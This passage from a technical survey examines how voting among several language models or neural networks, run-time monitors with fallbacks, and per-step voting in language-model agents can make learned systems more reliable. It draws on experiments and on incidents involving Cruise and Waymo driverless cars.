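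*R*<sub>single</sub> is the average reliability of the individual versions, *R*<sub>vote</sub> is the reliability of their vote, and *R*<sub>indep</sub> is the reliability the vote would have if each version's failures were spread randomly across the tests. A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as expected under independent failures, and 0 means that it didn't improve reliability.

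Suppose three programs each fail 3 of 30 tests, and a program counts as reliable only if it passes all of them, so *R*<sub>single</sub> is 0. If the failures were random, a majority would have a 2.8% chance of failing any one test, and the vote would pass all 30 with probability 0.972<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.43. If all three programs fail the same three tests, the vote fails them too, and the effectiveness is 0. If no two programs fail the same test, the vote passes all 30 and gains more than it would by chance. The researchers add up the gains over many groups before dividing, so that single cases like this don't distort the result.

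The measure was applied to solutions that twelve language models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. Solutions that failed three basic tests were excluded, much as in the acceptance test of 1986. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so dependence between versions eliminated more than half of the possible gain. When all three versions came from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.27.

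No pair of voting models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The researchers removed problems that were too easy or too hard and did not test the largest models, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform.

They also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They looked only at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two programs that share a fault can therefore look diverse in a test, but may fail together on other inputs.

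Studies conflict on whether better models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even when they come from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail on less similar sets of tests. The first study measured how often models agreed on a wrong option, while the second measured how much their failed tests overlapped, and the two used different tasks. A designer can't assume that better models will be more or less independent, and has to measure independence on the task at hand.

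### Votes on traffic signs and objects

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks to recognize German traffic signs. On about 6,300 test images, the networks were right 94.17%, 97.37% and 98.13% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least two of them would be wrong on only 0.31% of images. The majority vote was wrong on 2.12%, about seven times as many, while the best network alone was wrong on 1.87%.

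A weighted vote among the three networks did better. It added up the probabilities that the networks assigned to each sign, giving more weight to networks that had made fewer dangerous mistakes on a separate set of images. Confusing two speed limits, for example, counted ten times as much as a minor mix-up. The weighted vote was right on 98.40% of images and made 11 dangerous mistakes, compared with 17 for the best network. When the researchers divided the images differently, its lead over the best network shrank to only 0.19 percentage points, with 14 dangerous mistakes against 16.

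The researchers also altered the images to mislead the networks. Under a strong attack, the three networks got 47%, 57% and 55% of the signs right, and the majority vote got 62%. The formula for two out of three explains why voting helped so little, since it gives almost no improvement when *p* is close to one half. The weighted vote was hardly more accurate, but it made only 48 dangerous mistakes, compared with 118 for the best network and 338 for the plain majority vote. The majority vote's high count may be partly because it used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed.

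*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. It measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. The best detector alone scored 0.588. When two detectors had to agree, the best of the 35 possible groups of three scored 0.571. One group of four, in which any two could confirm an object, scored 0.609, but adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559.

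Majority voting may be the wrong rule for a braking system. Suppose each detector independently misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If two of three must agree, both rates fall to 0.03%. If any one detector can trigger the brakes, the car misses only one pedestrian in a million, but raises a false alarm in 3% of empty scenes. The tank's designer also let any one controller open the valve, but a needless opening does little harm there, whereas needless braking on a motorway is dangerous. In the simulator, Nagao and Machida found that the best group under the any-one rule scored 0.593, only just above the best single detector.

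### Which differences reduce dependence

Varying the prompt does very little to improve redundancy. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing prompt styles raised the redundancy effectiveness of three versions only from 0.41 to 0.44, while mixing programming languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 and mixing models from 0.27 to 0.44. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly offers even less variety, because all the answers come from the same training.

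Choosing models from different developers helps only modestly. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. On HuggingFace, the difference was about 7 points for a shared company and 8 for a shared base architecture. In the launch-interceptor experiment, 65% of the pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

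Models with different brand names may be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

Differences in architecture, the way a network is built, matter more for images. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) compared pairs of networks that read handwritten digits. Two fully connected networks, which link every input pixel to every unit in the next layer, were wrong on 1.6% and 1.5% of the images and agreed on a wrong digit on 1.12%. When a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, replaced one of them, the pair agreed on a wrong digit on only about 0.2%. But the convolutional network was also more accurate, with errors on 0.42% of images. If the two networks'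 errors had been independent, they would have agreed on a wrong digit on less than 0.01% of images, so their errors were still considerably dependent.

The object detectors followed the same pattern. Three detectors from the YOLO family were all wrong on 13% of the objects the system had to judge, while three detectors with different architectures were all wrong on only 5%.

Training the models on different data could reduce shared errors, but splitting an existing data set leaves each model with less training data. Doran and Reif trained two identical convolutional networks on separate halves of their images and added up the outputs. The pair was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. New data are more promising if they fill a gap in the old data. If none of three training sets contains people in reflective strips, three architectures may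 all miss a road worker wearing them. If only one set contains such images, the other two detectors can still outvote the one that detects him, so the team would do better to add the images to all three sets.

Different types of sensor measure different things, which gives a physical reason to expect them to fail differently. A radar measures distance and speed, so it doesn't depend on training data that covers every kind of clothing. It could still miss a pedestrian for other reasons, and a learned model that interprets the radar signal could bring back the problem of gaps in the data. Changing only a camera's position is not enough. Nagao and Machida ran one detector on the images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. With three cameras, the score under majority voting fell from 0.522 to 0.402, partly because they judged every camera by what the central one could see.

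A version that isn't learned avoids such gaps. For the tank, this is the fixed limit of 10 bar. For the road, nobody can write a complete pedestrian detector by hand, but a hand-written program could check whether any solid object is in the car's path without identifying it. None of the voting experiments above included a radar or a hand-written check, so the case for adding either rests on how they work, not on measured failures. People can also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 27 students did.

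### Why vote at all?

Voting can be useful even when the models' failures are not independent. If a third of all failures are shared, a vote among three models still removes almost two thirds of all failures, provided that the individual failure rates are low and similar. The benefit is greatest when a team has several versions and can't tell which is worst. A team that knows its best model should compare the vote with that model, because running three versions takes about three times as much computation and may still give worse results. Coding agents have made extra versions of conventional software cheap to write, which removes one of the oldest objections to N-version programming. Running the models on separate machines also protects against hardware faults that a second run on the same chip would repeat.

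Disagreement between models can show when an answer is doubtful. When Doran and Reif accepted a digit only if a fully connected and a convolutional network agreed on it, wrong outputs fell to 0.19%, from 0.42% for the better network alone, but the system gave no answer for 1.58% of the images. This trade-off suits a system that can pause or hand over to something else better than one that must act at once.

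Calculation alone can't show that voting turns a modest failure rate into a very small one, because models may share failures. Suppose the obstacle detector that fails once in a thousand times is used on a country road with one obstacle an hour. If three such detectors were independent, their vote would fail 0.000003 times an hour. That is below the limit of 0.00001 for the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508, even if every miss were dangerous. If they share a tenth of their failures, the rate is about 0.0001, ten times the limit. To stay below the limit, they could share no more than about 0.7% of their failures, and the experiments on language models, traffic signs and digits all found far more dependence than that.

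## Can a system detect a model's errors and fall back safely?

A designer can pair one capable model with a run-time monitor and a fallback, instead of voting among several models. The monitor checks during operation whether the model's input, internal state or output can be trusted. If the check fails, the system switches to the fallback, which should be something engineers trust more than the model, such as a simpler controller, a default output, a safe stop or a person.

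### From recovery blocks to Simplex

The structure is older than today's learned models. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, wanted programs to cope with mistakes left in their own design as well as with occasional hardware malfunctions. His recovery block works as follows:

1. The program saves its current state.
2. The primary version computes a result.
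3. An acceptance test checks the result, and the program continues if it passes.
4. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternate version.
5. If no alternate passes the test, the block reports an error.

The method works well when checking a result is easier than producing it. Sorting a million names quickly takes a complicated program, but the test only has to confirm that the names are in order and that none has been added or lost. Avižienis points out that a voter can use one general procedure for any task, whereas an acceptance test must be specific to each service. For a pedestrian detector, a complete acceptance test would have to find the pedestrians itself. The alternate may also share faults with the primary version, a problem that NASA (1983) included in its analysis of recovery-block reliability.

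Physical actions, such as turning a car's steering wheel, can't be undone the way a calculation can. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, therefore switches to a safe controller before the complex one can cause harm. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally intended for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they were running. Engineers now use the same structure, under the broader name of run-time assurance, for learned controllers.

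*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. Engineers can analyse one manoeuvre far more thoroughly than everything a pilot or a neural network might do.

### How the switching rule guarantees safety

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. The car's speed is *v*, its greatest possible acceleration is *a*, and the brakes slow it at a rate *b*. The monitor checks the situation every *t* seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The car then travels *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*, from which it needs (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) to stop. So the monitor lets the learned controller continue only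 if

*d* > *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and ten checks a second, the right side is 2.0 + 34.3, or about 36.4 metres. If the obstacle is further away than that, the controller may issue any command for the next tenth of a second, because the brakes can still stop the car after that. If it is closer, the monitor applies the brakes, which will stop the car in time because the previous check ensured there would be enough room. A car that starts at a safe distance therefore never hits the obstacle. The argument does not depend on how the learned controller behaves, so it holds even if the network is badly trained.

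Moving traffic makes the calculation harder. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of states a vehicle could reach within a short time and does the same for other vehicles. If the vehicle's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the safe controller takes over. The paper calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing such a system.

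The backup controller normally has to be proved safe too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before accepting a command, the system calculates whether the command and the backup manoeuvre after it would both be safe. If not, it carries out the last backup manoeuvre that passed the check. This means the backup controller can also be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

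Returning control to the learned controller has received less attention. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for doing so and a procedure for retraining the controller after it issues an unsafe command. The switching rule is still needed after retraining, because retraining can introduce new mistakes.

All these guarantees hold only if the numbers in the calculation are correct. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 4 m/s², the car in the example needs 53.5 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road would brake too late. The monitor also needs the correct value of *d*.

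### Why perception has no such rule

If *d* comes from a learned detector that misses the road worker, the monitor has no obstacle to include in its calculation and lets the car drive on. The proof covers bad decisions by the controller, but not a wrong description of the road.

The laws of motion limit where a car can be a tenth of a second from now, but no comparable law determines which pixels show a person. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) found no formal approach to monitoring a whole perception system (the part of a machine that interprets its sensor data) and proposed one. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) still listed how to derive a monitor's requirements from safety objectives as a key question.

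Recent proposals combine Simplex with other evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting the learned controller operate only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. For a car, many of those assumptions concern the surroundings, so checking them still requires perception.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, on the assumption that the model is more likely to be wrong about them. But novelty is an imperfect sign of error. A pedestrian detector may correctly find a person in a carnival costume that never appeared in training, and it may miss someone in a dark coat on a street like thousands of others in the training set.

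Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are unusual, and a model is wrong on 40 of them and on 60 of the other 9,800. Its error rate is 20% on unusual images and 0.6% on ordinary ones, so novelty is a strong warning sign, but a perfect novelty detector would still catch only 40 of the 100 errors, and 160 of its 200 alarms would be for correct outputs. Detection coverage, the share of errors that a monitor catches, therefore has to be measured directly, even when the monitor scores highly at recognising unfamiliar images.

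Range checks are most useful where physics sets the limit. Yang and Wang (2025) suggest one in *Taming Silent Failures* for a learned system that distributes electricity. It would check that the energy leaving a point in the network never exceeds the energy entering it, after allowing for storage. They have not tested this rule. Range checks still miss errors that fall within the limits, and they don't notice when a system wrongly returns an empty list of pedestrians.

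A confidence threshold rejects outputs with low scores, so it misses errors made with high confidence and people for whom the detector produced no score. Activation monitoring uses the network's internal values instead. Engineers run the training images through the network and record which units become active for each class. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the pattern is unfamiliar. This may reveal problems that don't show in the final score. But if the network processes a road worker's reflective strips as background, the pattern may match that of an empty street.

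Other monitors compare outputs with each other. A pedestrian who is 15 metres ahead in one image can't be gone a thirtieth of a second later, so a sudden disappearance suggests an error. This check works only if the detector found the person in the first place. Comparing two sensors can reveal a person whom one of them missed from the start, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. With three sensors, if the radar and laser scanner agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* uses a "diagnostic graph" to draw such conclusions for a whole system.

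Drift statistics, which the Finnish practitioners favoured, can show that the detector finds far fewer pedestrians per hour than it did last month, but it may have missed many people by the time the drop is visible.

### Where to set the threshold

Several of these monitors output a number, such as an input's distance from the training data, and someone has to set the threshold above which the fallback takes over.

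A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. A monitor that catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs will catch 90 of these errors and miss 10, so 0.1% of all outputs are undetected errors. It will also raise false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The fallback therefore takes over 585 times, on 5.9% of inputs. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, flag real errors, because correct outputs are 99 times as common as wrong ones.

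To find out how often the whole system fails, the designer has to include the fallback. If *p* is the model's error rate, *c* the monitor's detection coverage, *f* its false-alarm rate on correct outputs and *r* the fallback's failure rate, then

system failure rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*r*

The first term covers undetected errors, and the second covers failures of the fallback after an alarm. This table compares three possible thresholds for the same model, with a fallback that fails 2% of the time:

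| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms on correct outputs | Undetected errors | Fallback takes over | Alarms that are right | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.5% | 0.40% | 1.1% | 55% | 0.42% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 0.10% | 5.9% | 15% | 0.22% |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 0.01% | 30.7% | 3% | 0.62% |

The strict monitor misses almost no errors, but it sends nearly a third of all inputs to a fallback that is less reliable than the model. As a result, the system fails more often than it does with the lenient monitor. The best threshold therefore depends on the fallback, and a team that tunes the monitor without considering the fallback may choose the wrong threshold.

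*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly judges its monitor by how much safer it makes a perception component. It also counts unnecessary interventions against the monitor because they make the system less available.

The same arithmetic gives a rough requirement for a monitor on the obstacle detector in the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. On a country road, the detector fails once in 1,000 hours, 100 times the limit for the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508. If every miss is dangerous and the fallback is perfect, the monitor must catch more than 99% of the misses. In a city, where the detector fails 0.06 times an hour, the monitor must catch 99.98%.

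### How well a monitor performed in simulation

Yang and Wang's FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment) is one of the few such designs with a published detection rate for a driving system. Engineers write a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One of the paper's examples is

*G*((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ *F*<sub>[0, 0.1]</sub>(conf > 0.8))

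*G* means "always", and *F*<sub>[0, 0.1]</sub> means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". Under this rule, whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program converts the rule into a small monitor that runs beside the model.

Yang and Wang tested YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, in a driving simulator. They required it to report every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or street furniture that partly hid the pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult scenarios, the detector failed this requirement and gave no warning. The monitor flagged 29 of these, or 93.5%, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

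In one scenario, the car turned into low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor had a record of the pedestrian's earlier position and raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area. In the two scenarios that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that forbids the label "statue" when the object is truly a pedestrian. This rule would help during testing, when a simulator can supply the true label, but not on the road, where the car doesn't have it.

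There were so few failures that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur in as many as 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be one false alarm every 28 minutes of driving, which is a lot if the response is an emergency stop.

The definition of a failure limits the result more than the sample size does. Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the rule, and they built the monitor to enforce the same rule. In one failure the monitor caught, the detector's confidence fell to 0.6 for three images while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, but the detector never lost the person. The 93.5% is therefore a share of rule violations, and the paper doesn't report how many collisions a fallback would have prevented. The monitor also depended on tracking, and a road worker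 whom the detector never found would have no track to break off.

Even if the figure held on real roads, catching 93.5% of the country-road detector's misses would reduce its failures to 0.000065 an hour, still 6.5 times the limit.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* tested more complete software, the Apollo driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on several realistic failures recreated in another simulator. Its monitors outperformed the baselines and added negligible computation. In both experiments, though, the researchers chose the disturbances, and a new uniform for street cleaners or a citywide blackout may affect a monitor in ways they did not think to simulate.

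### When the system picks the wrong fallback

A monitor helps only if the response to its alarm is safe. A medical device that halts a treatment may harm the patient. Whether a car should stop at once or pull over first depends on where it is and what has just happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car could not avoid hitting her too. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to investigate and later published its findings. Before the collision, the car's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. Afterwards, it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), and she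 was seriously injured.

A map error contributed. The software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that, according to Exponent, the software also failed to detect where the woman was.

The system detected the collision and started a fallback, so the basic structure worked. Pulling over is often the better choice after a minor bump, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the choice between pulling over and stopping immediately depended on which part of the car had hit the woman, where she was and which lane the car was in, and the software was wrong about all three. An emergency stop after every contact would need none of this information, but it would leave more cars standing in traffic.

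The technical evidence comes from investigations that Cruise commissioned, and Koopman's (2024) analysis of the crash relies mainly on the same reports. However, the findings are unflattering to Cruise, and the company says its internal analysis agrees with them. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall that November.

Such shared causes can undo most of the benefit of a monitor. In the medium row of the table, the fallback failed on 2% of inputs, whether or not the model was right. If it instead fails on half of the inputs that the model gets wrong, because both depend on the same blinded camera, the system's failure rate rises from 0.22% to 0.65%, even though the monitor detects errors as well as before.

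### When every car needs help at once

Driverless cars often have a person as a fallback. Waymo, a robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car that is uncertain may request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before proceeding.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

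Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it manually. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) mentions "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but that appears to be the number of stops.

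*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it thinks its records miss many incidents.

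The hotline was meant to help when a car and its remote worker could not resolve a problem. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests, so the second fallback failed together with the first. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it has per car.

Such a team can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each send one request an hour and a worker needs one minute to answer each request. Twenty workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, well above the usual 800. If a blackout triples the requests to 2,400 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,200 every hour. A car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits an hour for an answer. The staffing was adequate while the cars needed help at different times, but the blackout was a common cause that affected them all.

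Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But more remote staff would not solve every problem. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may not realise which one has to move first.

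People also become less careful when most alarms are false. With the medium monitor, a worker who approved every flagged output without looking would be right 85% of the time, but would let through every error the monitor had caught.

Stopping doesn't always remain safe. During the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars idled in San Francisco gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A designer who treats stopping as a safe state also has to plan for how long the car can stay there and who will move it.

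After the December blackout, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is a drift statistic for the whole fleet. The company can also mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there send fewer requests and cross intersections "more decisively". This amounts to a more lenient threshold, which should reduce needless waiting but makes a remote worker less likely to catch the error if a car misjudges an intersection.

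Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A passenger in a May incident said his car sped up despite signs, lights and police. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the problem, but in a later incident three of its cars entered the same closed stretch of Route 101. The report does not link these incidents to the blackout update.

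## How do systems built from language-model agents tolerate faults?

In a software agent built on a language model, the model selects an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier has no safe state comparable to that of a stranded robotaxi, which can usually wait until someone fetches it.

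Suppose a company uses an agent to arrange business trips. The agent reads the traveller's calendar, searches for flights, reserves a hotel, pays, and emails the itinerary. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a wrong date at the start makes the later steps wrong too. The flight search belongs to another company and may be down or return old prices. The model writes free text, so two correct answers can differ in almost every word, and a voter can't simply compare them. Restoring a saved state can't undo payments and emails, because they take effect outside the system.

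### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to average no more than one error per 10,000 steps.

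In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to the same calculation for tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. They argue that errors are not independent and that some tokens are more likely to be wrong than others. In the studies they cite, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. They expect errors to concentrate in those tokens and become rare in the rest.

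Uneven errors alone don't make an agent more reliable. If 10 of 100 steps are difficult and fail 10% of the time, and the other 90 never fail, the agent succeeds 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% of the time, slightly less than if every step failed 1% of the time. But if a task of 1,000 steps still has only 10 difficult ones, the agent still succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every step failed 1% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of difficult tokens does grow more slowly than the text, but they infer this from other studies and haven't fitted their formula to data. Whether an agent's difficult steps also grow more slowly than its task depends on the task. An agent that checks 1,000 invoices will probably keep meeting new difficulties.

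### A million steps without an error

Voting at every step can keep errors from compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. The researchers used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

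They made a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call supplied the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system then

1. discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format;
2. counted the remaining responses as votes;
3. requested more responses until one answer led every other by *k* votes;
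4. passed the winning position on to the next call.

Suppose that only two answers occur at a step, the correct one with probability *p* and a single wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. This is the worst case, because wrong votes do less damage when they are spread over several answers. Consider any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* correct ones, so its probability is *p*<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>. Swapping every vote produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*<sup>*w*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *w*. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the total probabilities of the two outcomes. These add up to 1, which gives

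probability that the correct answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The whole task succeeds with this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For *p* = 99%, the results are:

| Required lead *k* | Wrong decisions | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

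Raising *k*, the required lead in votes, by one makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger *k*. The number of votes per step also rises slowly, averaging about 4.1 when *k* = 4.

The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that erred roughly once in 1,000 steps when its responses were short. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made fewer errors, but GPT-4.1-mini was the cheapest proprietary model for reaching a 95% chance of success. A lead of three was enough for that target, and the system completed every move correctly.

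### What the result depends on

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They use the puzzle only to test whether a model can carry out a known plan over a great many steps. The puzzle suits their method unusually well because the prompt contains the strategy, a few numbers describe the whole situation, and each step has one correct answer that a program can compare exactly. The trip agent has none of these advantages. Its next step may depend on a remark in an email from last week, and several hotels may be acceptable.

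The method also requires the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gets one step right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote with *k* = 4 lowers its chance of getting that step right to 16%. One such step is enough to make the task fail, even if the average error rate is very low.

The samples must also be nearly independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. This rules out strong dependence, but the test could easily miss a few difficult steps in a million. The full puzzle did contain such steps, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones.

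This is why discarding responses mattered. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same steps, where their errors could outvote the correct answer. The filter reduced these shared errors without checking responses against the correct move.

Repeated sampling helps with random errors but not when a model lacks a fact, because every sample then tends to contain the same mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues make this distinction but have no way to tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

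The task must also be divided into steps, which Meyerson and colleagues did by hand for the puzzle. In preliminary experiments, language models proposed divisions and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

### Voting on free text

*The Six Sigma Agent* applies a similar design to business documents, where correct answers can differ in wording. The system divides a task into small actions and sends each to several models. It converts every output into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups outputs with similar numbers, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" should count as votes for the same answer. A language model then picks the best output from the largest group.

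A single model makes that last choice, so other models cannot outvote it if it is wrong. For example, if "payment within 30 days" and "payment within 60 days" end up in the same group because they are so similar, that model alone decides between them.

The paper reports that this approach reduced errors from 5% for one model to 3.4 per million, the manufacturing standard in its title. According to its formula, if each output is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, seven or more of 13 outputs are wrong only about once in a million votes. But the system starts with five outputs and accepts an answer as soon as 60% of them agree, so if three of the first five agree on a wrong answer, the vote ends before the other eight are generated. Under the same assumptions, at least three of five outputs are wrong about 1,160 times per million.

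Elsewhere, the paper treats a 3–2 split as contested. Under that stricter rule, four or more wrong outputs could still decide the vote about 30 times per million. The real rate may be lower if the wrong answers differ, but the calculation for 13 votes doesn't show that.

Dependence between models weakens the claim further. The paper reports an error correlation *ρ* of about 0.08 between models from different families and gives this upper limit for a vote's error rate:

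error rate ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × error rate under independence + *ρp*

where *p* is here the error rate of one model. With *ρ* = 0.08 and *p* = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The formula can therefore guarantee only a rate more than a thousand times the one reported. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but solving the same formula for 13 votes gives about 0.00005. And counting 3.4 errors per million directly would require the correct answers to roughly a million actions just to observe three or four errors.

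*The Six Sigma Agent* justifies its majority votes by treating wrong answers as crash faults, in which a participant stops and sends nothing. Systems that have to reach agreement need 2*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* such faults. The analogy is poor because a model that produces a wrong answer still votes for that answer.

### Byzantine agreement among AI modules

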